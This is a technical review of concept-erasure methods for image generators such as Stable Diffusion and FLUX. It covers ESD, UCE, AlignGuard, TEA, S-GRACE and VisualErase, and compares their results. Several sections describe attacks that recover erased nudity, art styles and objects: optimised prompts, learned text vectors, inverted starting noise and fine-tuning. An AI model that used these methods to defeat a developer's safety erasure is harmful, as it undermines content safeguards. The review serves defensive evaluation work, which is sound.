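Stable Diffusion normally uses classifier-free guidance, which makes pictures follow their prompts more closely. At each step, the network predicts the noise once with the prompt and once without it, and the program exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t) + \alpha\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t)\big]$$

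Here z_t is the noisy latent at step t, c is the encoded prompt and α is a number above 1, such as 7.5. The part in brackets is the prompt's contribution.

Erased Stable Diffusion, or ESD, reverses that contribution for one concept. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, train the network towards this target:

$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) \;\leftarrow\; \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t) - \eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t)\big]$$

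Now c is the name of the concept to erase, θ* is a frozen copy of the original weights, and η sets the strength of the erasure.

Suppose that, for one number in the latent, the frozen copy predicts noise of 0.20 without a prompt and 0.50 with the prompt "nudity". The prompt adds 0.30, so with η at 1 the target is 0.20 − 0.30 = −0.10. If a user later enters that prompt and α is 7.5, the original model's guided prediction would be 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.30 = 2.45. If the trained model's prediction without a prompt has not changed, its guided prediction is 0.20 + 7.5 × (−0.30) = −2.05, so guidance now pushes the picture away from nudity as strongly as it used to push towards it.

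The method needs no images, only the concept's name, because the model generates the half-finished pictures it trains on. Training takes 1,000 steps, but the effect depends more on which weights are trained. Stable Diffusion's denoising network is a U-Net, which processes the picture at several resolutions. The prompt enters it through cross-attention layers, where each part of the picture draws on the relevant words. ESD-x trains only these layers, while ESD-u trains the rest of the U-Net. Gandikota and colleagues recommend ESD-x for an artist's style, since erasing Van Gogh with ESD-u also altered other painters' styles. They use ESD-u for nudity because it can appear even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

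I2P is a benchmark of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated 796 images from these prompts in which a detector found exposed body parts, and ESD-u reduced this to 134. Raising η from 1 to 10 increased the reduction from 83 to 92 per cent, but also increased the loss of accuracy on images of ordinary objects from 7 to 34 per cent.

Erasing whole classes of objects caused more damage. Averaged over ten classes, a classifier recognised the erased object in 12.6 per cent of pictures, down from 78.2, but its accuracy on the other nine classes also fell, from 78.2 to 63.2 per cent. Some erasures were superficial. The model with "church" erased mostly stopped drawing crosses, but the classifier still recognised a church in 54.2 per cent of its pictures.

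### Editing the weights directly

Unified Concept Editing, or UCE, replaces training with a single calculation. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, change only two matrices in each cross-attention layer. The key matrix helps to determine which words each part of the picture draws on, and the value matrix determines what those words contribute. For either matrix, with original weights W_old, UCE finds the new matrix W that minimises:

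$$\sum_{i \in E} \lVert W c_i - W_{\text{old}}\,c_i^* \rVert^2 + \sum_{j \in P} \lVert W c_j - W_{\text{old}}\,c_j \rVert^2$$

The set E contains the text vectors of concepts to erase, and each c_i* is the vector of a replacement. An artist's name might become "art", and "nudity" becomes an empty prompt. The set P contains concepts to preserve. The first sum makes the layer treat an erased name as its replacement, and the second keeps its response to the preserved names the same. Because the expression is quadratic in W, its minimum has an exact formula:

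$$W = \Big(\sum_{i \in E} W_{\text{old}}\,c_i^* c_i^\top + \sum_{j \in P} W_{\text{old}}\,c_j c_j^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_{i \in E} c_i c_i^\top + \sum_{j \in P} c_j c_j^\top\Big)^{-1}$$

The calculation takes less than a minute and uses only text. It can erase many concepts at once, but a single matrix can't always satisfy every term exactly, so concepts with similar vectors may interfere. In the UCE paper, erasing 100 artists barely affected image quality, but erasing 500 severely degraded it. The Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how much generated pictures differ statistically from real ones, rose from about 15 to 72.

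UCE was better than ESD-u at erasing objects. The classifier recognised the erased object in only 2.6 per cent of pictures, and its accuracy on the other classes did not fall. But UCE reduced nudity on I2P by 49 per cent, compared with 64 per cent for ESD-u in the same paper. UCE's weaker result makes sense, since it redirects the word "nudity" and a prompt can produce nudity without containing that word. The earlier ESD paper had reported 83 per cent for ESD-u, so even results from overlapping teams on the same prompts are hard to compare across papers.

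### Training on pairs of pictures

AlignGuard, formerly called SafetyDPO, trains an image generator on pairs of pictures, one unsafe and one showing what the model should draw instead. Liu and colleagues started with 723 harmful concepts in seven categories, including violence, hate and sexual content. A language model wrote prompts about these concepts, then rewrote each prompt without the harmful element. The generator drew both versions, producing 23,690 pairs without any human labelling. The researchers used 15,690 of these pairs for training.

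The training uses direct preference optimisation, with denoising errors in place of the probabilities of answers:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\Big(-\beta\,\big[(\ell_\theta(x^S) - \ell_{\text{ref}}(x^S)) - (\ell_\theta(x^U) - \ell_{\text{ref}}(x^U))\big]\Big)$$

Here x^S is the safe picture and x^U the unsafe one. ℓ_θ is the trained model's error when it predicts the noise added to a picture, and ℓ_ref is the same error for the frozen original model. The loss falls when the trained model gets better at denoising the safe picture, or worse at denoising the unsafe one, compared with the original. AlignGuard applies this loss twice to each pair, once with the unsafe prompt to teach the model to ignore the harmful part of the request, and once with the safe prompt to help preserve its ability to follow harmless requests.

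Liu and colleagues trained a separate LoRA of rank 4 for each of seven categories, which took about two hours per category on one GPU for Stable Diffusion 1.5. They then ran 100 unsafe prompts through all seven LoRAs and merged them, taking each unit of the network from the LoRA that most often produced the strongest response in that unit. With the merged LoRA, 4 to 9 per cent of pictures were flagged, depending on the category, compared with 16 to 22 per cent for a single LoRA trained on all the categories.

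The table gives the percentage of pictures from unsafe prompts that the classifiers flagged. AlignGuard's own test set comes from the same process as its training data, while people wrote the prompts in the other two. The last column shows how well pictures match ordinary captions (higher is better).

| Method (Stable Diffusion 1.5) | AlignGuard's test set | I2P | Unsafe Diffusion | Match to captions |
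|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 51 | 36 | 52 | 33.52 |
| UCE | 33 | 30 | 38 | 32.01 |
| ESD-u | 22 | 25 | 21 | 29.61 |
| AlignGuard | 7 | 11 | 16 | 32.32 |

The same measure gives 6 per cent for COCO, a collection of ordinary captioned photographs, so AlignGuard's 7 per cent is close to the lowest rate these classifiers could give. (For I2P, the paper's text gives 8 per cent, which its table lists for a larger model, SDXL.) The comparison with the other methods favours AlignGuard, which had thousands of examples of what the seven categories include. ESD-u and UCE collapsed when Liu and colleagues gave them all 723 concepts, so the table shows versions that received only the category names.

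The LoRAs may also have learned something broader than their categories. With the LoRA trained on hate, 11 per cent of sexual prompts still produced flagged pictures, compared with 16 per cent for the LoRA trained on sexual content. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because the categories share visual features. A general preference for tamer pictures would have the same effect, and testing on COCO's ordinary captions would not necessarily reveal it.

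### What else disappears

Quality scores on ordinary captions are a poor measure of how well a model still draws harmless concepts close to the erased one. In *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5, including ESD and UCE but not AlignGuard. They erased 33 concepts, including celebrities, artists, cartoon characters and three kinds of "not safe for work" (NSFW) content. For each concept, they used about 10,000 varied prompts to check how often the model still drew it. To test the effect on nearby concepts, they also asked for 100 other things whose names were closest to the erased concept in CLIP's representation.

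The table gives the percentage of pictures that contained the erased concept (lower is better) and the percentage of requests for related things that succeeded (higher is better). Receler, which adds a small trained component to the network, removed concepts most effectively overall.

| Method | Erased concept, all | Related things, all | Erased concept, NSFW | Related things, NSFW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
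| Original | 64.9 | 59.2 | 64.7 | 60.9 |
| ESD | 14.3 | 26.0 | 34.3 | 12.4 |
| UCE | 25.0 | 53.5 | 60.3 | 57.1 |
| Receler | 8.6 | 31.6 | 27.2 | 32.7 |

UCE preserved most related concepts but removed almost no NSFW content. ESD removed about half of that content, along with most of the related concepts. Some of this loss may be desirable, because the words nearest to "nudity" could include near-synonyms that a developer would also want to suppress. That reason doesn't apply to the cartoon characters. After Moon and colleagues erased Pikachu, a yellow character, the share of banana requests that produced a banana fell from 80 per cent to 60 with UCE, 20 with ESD and 10 with Receler. Each figure comes from only ten pictures, but several other harmless requests show similar losses.

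Most of this would not have shown up in FID on ordinary captions, which rose only from 13.2 to 14.2 with ESD, averaged over all the concepts. For nudity, the closest harmless concept is the human body, and *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation* (2024) reports that erasing "nudity" worsens pictures of "woman" and "person".

Better descriptions of the concept to be erased may help. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Text Prompts* that methods based on a few words miss other ways of describing a concept, while methods that add reference images can suppress harmless things with a similar shape or setting. Their method, TICoE, combines many phrasings with images so that erasing guns, for example, should leave cameras intact.

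### Filtering the training data

Instead of erasing content from a trained model, a developer can leave it out of the training data. The best-documented comparison involves an old model, Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers filtered explicit images out of its data in 2022 and spent about 150,000 GPU-hours on training. On the I2P prompts, the ESD paper found exposed body parts in 417 of version 2.0's pictures, compared with 796 for version 1.4 and 134 for version 1.4 after ESD-u. Filtering roughly halved the number of such pictures but took far more compute than erasure, and users complained that picture quality had suffered.

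That doesn't show that filtering is inherently weaker. The filter presumably missed some images, and nobody trained an otherwise identical model on unfiltered data, so other differences between the versions may have contributed. Filtering also leaves an attacker less to recover, because the model learned little about the content in the first place, and a count of nude pictures doesn't measure this advantage.

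Some developers still filter training data. The Qwen team, for example, used an NSFW filter for Qwen-Image-2.0. But readers can't tell from a report of filtering how much the filter missed or what the model can still draw.

### Do the methods work on newer generators?

Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 are U-Nets that predict noise. Newer generators, such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Black Forest Labs' FLUX family, are transformers trained with flow matching. They replace separate cross-attention layers with joint attention, which processes text and image tokens together so that each can draw on the other.

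UCE does not fit joint attention well. It works by redirecting a fixed text vector, and *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) describes it as applicable to any model with linear cross-attention projections. In joint attention, the text tokens change from layer to layer as they absorb information from the partly generated image, so after the first layer there is no longer one fixed vector for "nudity" to put into the formula.

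ESD should be easier to adapt, since a flow-matching model's predictions with and without a prompt also differ, and training could reverse that difference. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) instead calls ESD fundamentally incompatible with Stable Diffusion 3 because the newer model's schedule disrupts the denoising path that ESD relies on. That seems too strong, because ESD sets its target separately at each step. In *TEA*, Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026) also cite recent work that extends erasure to transformers like Stable Diffusion 3 by fine-tuning their attention layers, though they describe the area as largely unexplored. AlignGuard's loss needs only a prediction error, which flow matching also provides, but Liu and colleagues tested it only on U-Nets.

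TEA avoids the problem by training only the text encoder. It uses pairs of prompts, such as one about a topless woman in a garden and one about a woman in a summer dress in the same garden. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the encoder's vectors for the two kinds of prompt, while the encoder learns to make them indistinguishable. Another loss keeps the vectors for harmless prompts close to their original values. If the encoder succeeds completely, the denoising network can't draw nudity more often for one kind of prompt than for the other. This guarantee covers only prompts like those in training, and an attacker can choose different ones.

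TEA takes seconds to train, and Farashah and colleagues report that attacks on Stable Diffusion 3.5 succeeded less often against it than against the other methods they compared. But TEA leaves the denoising network unchanged, so anyone with the model's files can put the original text encoder back and recover all the withheld content.

### Removed, or only disconnected?

TEA disconnects a concept from the words for it, but the model can still draw the concept. Lu and colleagues examined whether methods that change the denoising network remove that ability. They distinguish avoidance, where the model steers away from a concept it can still draw, from destruction, where the model becomes unlikely to draw the concept however generation starts.

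Researchers erased ten kinds of object and three art styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then tried to recover them without changing the weights. In one test, they used the concept's name as the prompt and added extra noise at every step so that the process could reach a wider range of images. In another, the original model ran the first 5 of 50 denoising steps and the erased model finished the picture. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognised the erased concept. The last column gives the classifier's accuracy on unrelated concepts, where higher is better.

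| Method | Name only | Name with extra noise | Unfinished picture | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 21.9 | 42.7 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 30.7 | 37.8 | 71.3 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 27.7 | 32.5 | 70.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 52.2 |

When the prompt is only the concept's name, all five methods look successful. The other tests suggest that UCE and both versions of ESD mostly disconnect the concept from the prompt. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to get worse at denoising pictures of the concept, and STEREO, which searches for prompts that revive the concept and trains against them, seem to remove much more of it. Even so, the STEREO model still produced the concept in 21.2 per cent of pictures when it took over from the original model after 10 steps. Models trained with either of these two methods were also much worse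 at drawing unrelated things.

Neither test is conclusive. In the extra-noise test, Lu and colleagues kept the best of several pictures, which would raise the success rate even without the added noise. An unfinished picture may already contain the outline of a dog, which a model could sharpen even if it had learned little about dogs. Testing a model trained without pictures of dogs would show how much of the 42.7 per cent comes from the outline.

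Lu and colleagues did not test AlignGuard or the erasure of nudity. Like gradient ascent, AlignGuard's loss rewards the model for getting worse at denoising unsafe pictures. But it also rewards drawing a safe picture for an unsafe prompt, which a model could learn by redirection alone. Liu and colleagues say that merging the LoRA into the weights makes the change difficult to reverse, but this needs to be tested by training the merged model further.

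## Can optimised inputs bring withheld content back?

Lu and colleagues sometimes recovered an erased object by adding random noise or by supplying an unfinished picture. An attacker can go further by optimising the input for the particular model, and researchers have done this with the prompt, the text vectors and the starting noise.

Anyone can type a prompt into a hosted service, but inserting a text vector or choosing the noise usually requires a copy of the model. Someone with a copy could fine-tune it instead, so these two attacks are more useful as tests of what the weights still contain than as practical threats. Nearly all the results are for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and may not hold for newer generators.

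### Searching for words

UnlearnDiffAtk, a common test since 2023, adds a few optimised tokens to a prompt. It uses the unlearned model's gradients to find tokens that help the model denoise a picture of the erased concept, so it needs white-box access.

In *ReLAPSe*, Kolton, Marzol and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write prompts that bring back a concept erased from an image model. A prompt earns a reward if it helps the image model predict the noise added to a reference picture of the concept better than an empty prompt does, because such a prompt still gives the model information about the concept. Computing the reward requires the model's internal noise predictions but not its gradients. A hosted service gives customers neither, but the finished prompts are ordinary text that anyone could type.

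The method worked best when the researchers trained the prompt writer separately for each reference picture. With ESD, the erased model produced nudity for 20 per cent of the test prompts without an attack, 73 per cent with UnlearnDiffAtk and 100 per cent with ReLAPSe. With UCE, the rates were 22, 80 and 99 per cent. The success rate for recovering objects erased with ESD also rose, from 14 to 96 per cent for churches and from 2 to 64 per cent for tench, a kind of fish. Van Gogh's style was harder to recover, and its rate rose from 2 to 44 per cent.

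Kolton and colleagues also trained a single prompt writer on all the reference pictures, which avoids a new search for each one. It recovered nudity 96 per cent of the time from ESD but only 50 per cent of the time from UCE, well below UnlearnDiffAtk's rate.

ReLAPSe's scoring is generous because an attack succeeds if any of several prompts works, and the rates include requests that already worked without an attack. Kolton and colleagues also copied UnlearnDiffAtk's results from earlier papers, so the two attacks may not have had the same number of attempts. In their example for parachutes, the rewritten prompt still contains the word "parachute" and mostly adds scenery. If prompts like that succeed, the erasure has failed for some ordinary descriptions of the concept, and the attack has not found an unusual input that recovers it.

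Feedback from the image generator may not be essential either. ZIUM, an earlier attack, relies on a language model's reasoning without this feedback. In the figures Kolton and colleagues cite, it recovered Van Gogh's style from ESD 86 per cent of the time, nearly twice ReLAPSe's rate.

A successful prompt shows that the model can still draw the concept and that some wording still leads to it. Recovery through prompts is the most worrying kind for a hosted service, because one person can find the prompts and share them with people who have no special access.

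### Learning a new text vector

In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods for Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023), Pham, Marshall and colleagues gave an early demonstration that erased concepts can be recovered. The text encoder starts by looking up a vector for each token in the prompt. Someone with the model's weights can insert a vector that doesn't belong to any existing token. Pham and colleagues used textual inversion, which optimises such a vector until it helps the model denoise a small set of example pictures of the concept. The attacker then uses the vector in a prompt as if it were the concept's name.

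*TINA* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reran this attack on several erased versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4. The attack recovered nudity 75 per cent of the time from ESD and 49 per cent from UCE. It recovered Van Gogh's style from ESD only 8 per cent of the time. But Xiang and colleagues note that it often produced portraits of Van Gogh instead of pictures in his style, so the low rate doesn't show that the model had lost the style.

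When a learned vector makes the model produce a withheld concept, the denoising network can still draw that concept, even if no known prompt makes it do so. But people also use textual inversion to teach generators subjects that were not in their training data, so some of what the attack recovers may come from the example pictures. Running the attack on a model trained without the concept would show how much. The vector has only 768 numbers in Stable Diffusion 1.4, too few to store much detail about the pictures, so the network probably supplies most of what appears.

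### Choosing the starting noise

TINA brings back an erased concept without text, by finding initial noise from which the erased model will draw it. Stable Diffusion can run without randomness after the initial noise, so that the same noise and prompt always produce the same picture. Inversion runs this process backwards to estimate which noise would lead to a given picture. TINA inverts a picture of the concept through the erased model with an empty prompt, correcting the estimate at each step because small errors build up. The model then starts from that noise, again with an empty prompt, and redraws the picture. The attacker needs white-box access and a picture that already shows the concept.

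Xiang and colleagues tested 12 erasure methods, though not every method on every concept. TINA recovered nudity from both ESD and UCE 82 per cent of the time. Against ESD, it recovered Van Gogh's style and tench 70 per cent of the time each. However, UnlearnDiffAtk did better than TINA against two of the eight methods in the Van Gogh test. The researchers also used ESD to erase parachutes from PixArt, a transformer-based generator, and then recovered them, but they give only example pictures, not a success rate.

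They conclude that current methods break the link between text and images but leave the visual knowledge in the weights. This criticism also applies to the more robust methods, since most of those defend against text inputs too.

### Training against the attacks

Robust erasure applies adversarial training to concepts. The methods alternate between two optimisation problems:

$$a \leftarrow \arg\min_{a}\, L_{\text{adv}}(a;\,\theta), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \arg\min_{\theta}\, L_{\text{era}}(\theta;\,a)$$

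Here, *a* is an input, usually a text vector, and θ stands for the weights being trained. The first step searches for an input that brings the concept back in the current model. The second changes the weights so that this input no longer works. The two steps then repeat.

In *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Yin, Tian and colleagues (2025) compared several of these methods, including their own S-GRACE. They erased nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and judged the results with NudeNet, a detector of exposed body parts. Under UnlearnDiffAtk, the original model produced nudity for every prompt, and the ESD version did so for 80 per cent. On ordinary captions, the original had an FID of 14.05 (lower is better) and scored 31.34 for how well its pictures matched the captions (higher is better).

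#### AdvUnlearn, RECE and STEREO

AdvUnlearn (2024) usually trains the text encoder. It reduced UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate to 21 per cent, but the search and training took almost 20 hours. FID rose to 15.04, and the score for matching captions fell to 29.30, the largest drop among these methods.

Like UCE, RECE (also from 2024) edits the cross-attention layers with an exact formula. It uses only three vectors that revive the concept, finishes in seconds and barely affects picture quality, with an FID of 14.45 and a caption score of 30.95. UnlearnDiffAtk still succeeded against it 65 per cent of the time.

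STEREO, from 2025, uses Pham and colleagues' attack for its search and takes about 40 minutes. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against it 31 per cent of the time. Its caption score of 30.23 was better than AdvUnlearn's, but its FID of 15.70 was worse.

#### S-GRACE

Yin and colleagues attribute the heavy computation in robust erasure to the search. At every step, an exact search would measure how well a candidate vector helps the model predict many samples of noise at many stages of denoising. AdvUnlearn saves time by drawing one new sample for each search step. S-GRACE needs even less computation because it keeps the same sample throughout a search. To compensate, it adds a term that keeps the candidate close in meaning to the concept's name.

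S-GRACE then trains the text encoder with a loss that has three parts. For one vector a found by the search and one harmless phrase h, the loss is:

$$\big[1 + s(T(c),\, T_\theta(a))\big] + \alpha\big[1 - s(T(a),\, T_\theta(a))\big] + \beta\,\lVert T(h) - T_\theta(h)\rVert^2$$

T is the original encoder, T_θ is the one in training, c is the concept's name and s measures similarity from −1 to 1. The first part pushes the encoded vector away from the concept. The second stops the vector from moving too far from its original encoding, so it ends up near something related but acceptable. The third preserves harmless phrases that a language model listed as often appearing with the concept. The constants α and β weight the second and third parts.

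This took four minutes and reduced UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate to 13 per cent. FID rose to 15.01, and the caption score fell to 29.44. Without the similarity term in the search, the attack succeeded 74 per cent of the time, so the quick search depends heavily on it.

Setting either α or β to zero reduced the attack's success rate to zero, but FID rose to around 90 and the pictures no longer matched their captions. Yin and colleagues point out that a model that can't draw coherent pictures is trivially robust. A low attack success rate therefore means little without a measure of ordinary picture quality.

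S-GRACE did much worse on concepts that are harder to define. UnlearnDiffAtk still succeeded 73 per cent of the time against a version trained to erase "illegal activity", compared with 97 per cent against the original model. The search often found vectors that did not represent this concept, so the training had the wrong target.

#### When the attack changes

Yin and colleagues report that Pham and colleagues' attack still recovered nudity from S-GRACE 60 per cent of the time and from AdvUnlearn 58 per cent of the time. It succeeded only 6 per cent of the time against STEREO, presumably because STEREO trains against that attack.

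ReLAPSe had similar success with a different kind of input. UnlearnDiffAtk recovered nudity from AdvUnlearn 22 per cent of the time in the figures that Kolton and colleagues cite, while ReLAPSe managed 94 per cent. ReLAPSe also recovered Van Gogh's style from AdvUnlearn 74 per cent of the time, while UnlearnDiffAtk never did. The generous scoring may explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it. Training against one kind of attack seems to protect best against similar attacks.

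#### TEA

TEA avoids this problem, at least during training, because it does not search for attacks. Farashah and colleagues justify training the text encoder against a discriminator with an upper limit on how often the concept can appear:

$$R_{\text{concept}} \le R_{\text{safe}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d$$

The two R terms are the probabilities that a picture shows the concept when the prompt is about the concept and when the prompt is safe. The distance d measures how well the best classifier, from a suitably broad class, can separate the encoder's vectors for the two kinds of prompt. It is twice the difference between the rates at which this classifier flags them. If the classifier flags 60 per cent of the vectors from concept prompts and 50 per cent of those from safe prompts, then d is 0.2, and concept prompts can produce the concept at most 10 percentage points more often than safe prompts.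 But the real d is unknown, because TEA's discriminator is a small network that is given only 250 pairs of prompts.

TEA worked well against attack prompts from three earlier projects. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, it reduced their average success rate from 92.6 to 1.1 per cent, while the caption score fell from 31.45 to 30.72. Against AdvUnlearn, the same prompts succeeded 1.4 per cent of the time on average, so TEA was hardly more robust, but its pictures fitted their captions better and it trained far faster. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, TEA reduced the average success rate from 42.8 to 7.5 per cent. The caption score fell from 32.25 to 31.13, a larger drop than with either of the two competing methods.

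TEA applies the discriminator to every token in a prompt. When Farashah and colleagues applied it only to the words that named the concept, one set of attack prompts succeeded 28 per cent of the time instead of 1 per cent. The text encoder mixes information between tokens, so the vectors for "woman" and "garden" can still show that the prompt contained the word "nude".

Farashah and colleagues also moved the trained encoders from Stable Diffusion 3.5 to FLUX.1-dev, which uses the same encoder designs, without further training. The average attack success rate fell from 66 to 25 per cent. In their white-box tests on nudity, all three attacks, including UnlearnDiffAtk, succeeded less often against TEA than against any other method in the comparison. On models trained to forget ten celebrities, TEA and AdvUnlearn were about equally robust. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded in 2 of 50 images with TEA and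 3 of 50 with AdvUnlearn, while another attack, Ring-A-Bell, succeeded in 2 of 250 images with TEA and none with AdvUnlearn.

### Do defences against text miss visual knowledge?

By its own measure, TINA recovered nudity from models treated with the robust methods 80 per cent of the time for RECE, 79 per cent for AdvUnlearn and 81 per cent for STEREO. UnlearnDiffAtk reached 63, 23 and 25 per cent in the same tests. TINA's weakest result was 44 per cent, for Van Gogh's style after STEREO. The failed pictures kept the original's composition but lost its brushwork and colours, so STEREO may have damaged some of the network's ability to draw the style.

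TINA's success against AdvUnlearn is to be expected if only the text encoder has changed. The denoising network is then the original one, and the new encoder can do little to block the content when the prompt is empty. S-GRACE and TEA also leave the denoising network unchanged. Neither paper tests an attack without text, but TINA would probably work against both methods.

The results are harder to interpret for methods that do change the denoising network. The starting noise in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 16,384 numbers, as many as the latent of the finished picture. TINA chooses all of them to reproduce one particular picture, so the noise itself might contain most of that picture. A network that is good at denoising in general might then reconstruct the picture even if it had never learned the concept.

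Xiang and colleagues offer some evidence against this. The noise for churches, parachutes, tench and garbage trucks looks much the same, but the activations it produces in the erased network form a separate cluster for each concept. They take this as a sign that the knowledge is still there. But pictures of churches and fish differ in many ways, so a network that had learned neither would probably also respond to them differently.

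Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide a useful comparison with the original model in *VisualErase*, using TINA+, a later version of their attack. The *TINA* and *VisualErase* papers share most of their authors.

 

The table gives the percentage of pictures that a vision-language model judged to show explicit nudity. All the rows use Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the same judge. S-GRACE and TEA are missing because nobody has reported results for them under these conditions. The last row shows results for the method that the *VisualErase* paper proposes.

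| Method | Plain prompts | UnlearnDiffAtk | Learned text vector | TINA+ | Match to captions | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 35.6 | 39.8 | 3.5 | 42.4 | 26.6 | 14.0 |
| ESD | 2.5 | 5.6 | 46.5 | 39.0 | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| UCE | 0.0 | 7.7 | 14.8 | 41.5 | 26.4 | 14.3 |
| RECE | 0.8 | 2.1 | 21.8 | 41.5 | 26.2 | 14.5 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.0 | 0.7 | 49.3 | 44.9 | 24.1 | 15.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 47.5 | 25.3 | 15.7 |
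| VisualErase | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 26.6 | 15.5 |

TINA+ worked about as well on the older erased models as on the original, so in this test their erasure training had almost no effect on generation without text. This result would be expected if the visual knowledge had survived intact, but also if the noise carried the picture. The zero in the last row shows that changing the weights can stop the reconstruction, which rules out the simplest version of the second explanation, that the noise alone is enough.

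The results for Van Gogh's style vary more. TINA+ succeeded 76 per cent of the time on the original model, 60 to 74 per cent on most of the erased models, and 46 per cent on the one erased with STEREO. STEREO therefore removed a good part of what this attack can recover, although it was designed to resist text-based attacks.

The column for the learned text vector is less reliable. On the original model, this attack produced nudity far less often than plain prompts did, which suggests the attack may not have been working properly.

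Measured success rates also depend heavily on which judge decides whether a picture is explicit. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against ESD 76 per cent of the time in the TINA paper, which used NudeNet, but only 5.6 per cent of the time in tests by Xiang and colleagues, who changed judges because NudeNet often flagged pictures that were censored or not explicit. Farashah and colleagues found the same problem with FLUX. On one set of attack prompts, NudeNet flagged 68 per cent of the original model's pictures, while a vision-language judge rated only 12 per cent of them as sexually unsafe. ReLAPSe's 100 per cent success rate against ESD also comes from a nudity detector, so it may include many pictures that a person would not call explicit.

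### Changing what the network draws without text

VisualErase trains the denoising network on pairs of pictures. One picture shows the concept to be erased, and the other is an edited copy of the same scene without it. To make the copy, an image editor adds clothing to remove nudity, or turns a painting in Van Gogh's style into a realistic picture.

Training adds noise ε to the latent of the first picture, z_src, to get a noisy latent z_t:

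$$z_t = \alpha_t\, z_{\text{src}} + \sigma_t\, \epsilon$$

The numbers α_t and σ_t set how much of the picture and how much noise the mixture contains at step t. If the network predicts the noise correctly, removing it gives back the first picture. VisualErase instead calculates the noise prediction that would lead to the edited picture, z_ref:

$$\epsilon_{\text{redir}} = \frac{z_t - \alpha_t\, z_{\text{ref}}}{\sigma_t}$$

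Suppose one number in the latent is 0.8 in the first picture and 0.2 in the edited one, and that α_t = 0.8, σ_t = 0.6 and the noise ε = 0.5. The noisy value is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.94. Ordinary training would train the network to predict the added noise, 0.5, but VisualErase trains it to predict (0.94 − 0.8 × 0.2) / 0.6 = 1.3. Subtracting 0.6 × 1.3 from the noisy value and dividing by α_t gives 0.2, the value in the edited picture.

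The network learns this target both with the picture's prompt and with an empty prompt. Another loss keeps its predictions for the edited pictures close to those of the original model, so that it can still draw other things.

Most of the resistance to TINA+ comes from training with the empty prompt. When Xiang and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style using only the pictures' prompts, TINA+ still succeeded 66 per cent of the time. Training with only the empty prompt reduced this to 2 per cent, and using both reduced it to zero. Using both also raised FID to 22.0, but adding the loss that preserves other content brought it down to 14.7. Resistance also depended on which weights they trained. TINA+ succeeded 46 per cent of the time when they updated only the key and value matrices in the cross-attention layers, which UCE edits.

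VisualErase also did well on a celebrity's face, where TINA+ succeeded 6 per cent of the time, compared with 94 per cent against STEREO. Its results on nudity are imperfect despite the zeros, because the model sometimes draws a blur over the body instead of clothing. The judge that replaced NudeNet reasonably counts these pictures as safe, but the change probably improved VisualErase's score.

VisualErase trains the network to handle noisy pictures of the concept with an empty prompt, which is much the same situation that TINA+ creates. STEREO likewise did well against the attack it had trained on, but then failed against TINA. None of the seven attacks in the paper was designed with knowledge of VisualErase. An adaptive attacker could optimise a text vector and the starting noise together, or start from a partly denoised picture as Lu and colleagues did, but the paper reports no test of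 either.

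## Can further training bring withheld content back?

People often fine-tune an image generator to add a face, a product or a drawing style. Someone with the weights can also fine-tune it to recover what its developer erased. Relearning, the return of suppressed content after further training, can also happen by accident.

### Harmless customisation

In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) erased content from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1 with seven methods, then fine-tuned the resulting models on ordinary data. In one test, they erased 100 celebrities and trained on pictures of other celebrities. In another, they erased cars, ships and birds and trained on other objects. A third test covered unsafe content (self-harm, hate, violence and harassment).

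The table gives the percentage of pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 in which a classifier found the erased content, before and after fine-tuning. EraseDiff trains the network to forget, while MACE combines an exact formula like UCE's with LoRA training.

| Method | Celebrities, before | Celebrities, after | Objects, before | Objects, after | Unsafe, before | Unsafe, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
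| ESD | 14.4 | 95.0 | 19.2 | 99.0 | 54.7 | 84.0 |
| EraseDiff | 0.0 | 69.3 | 0.2 | 99.5 | 31.7 | 87.6 |
| MACE | 4.2 | 39.1 | 4.5 | 3.3 | 27.5 | 31.9 |
| UCE | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 64.9 | 67.0 |

After ESD had erased the celebrities, further training let the model generate nearly all of them again, although none appeared in the new training pictures. The model can't have learned their faces from those pictures, so the faces must still have been in its weights. This is clearer evidence than TINA's results that ESD disconnects a concept rather than removing it, because TINA's starting noise may already contain part of the picture.

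The new pictures came from the same domain as the erased content, although Suriyakumar and colleagues call them "seemingly unrelated". Training on named celebrities probably strengthened the general link between a name and a face, which ESD had weakened. Fine-tuning the model on landscapes might bring back much less of the erased content.

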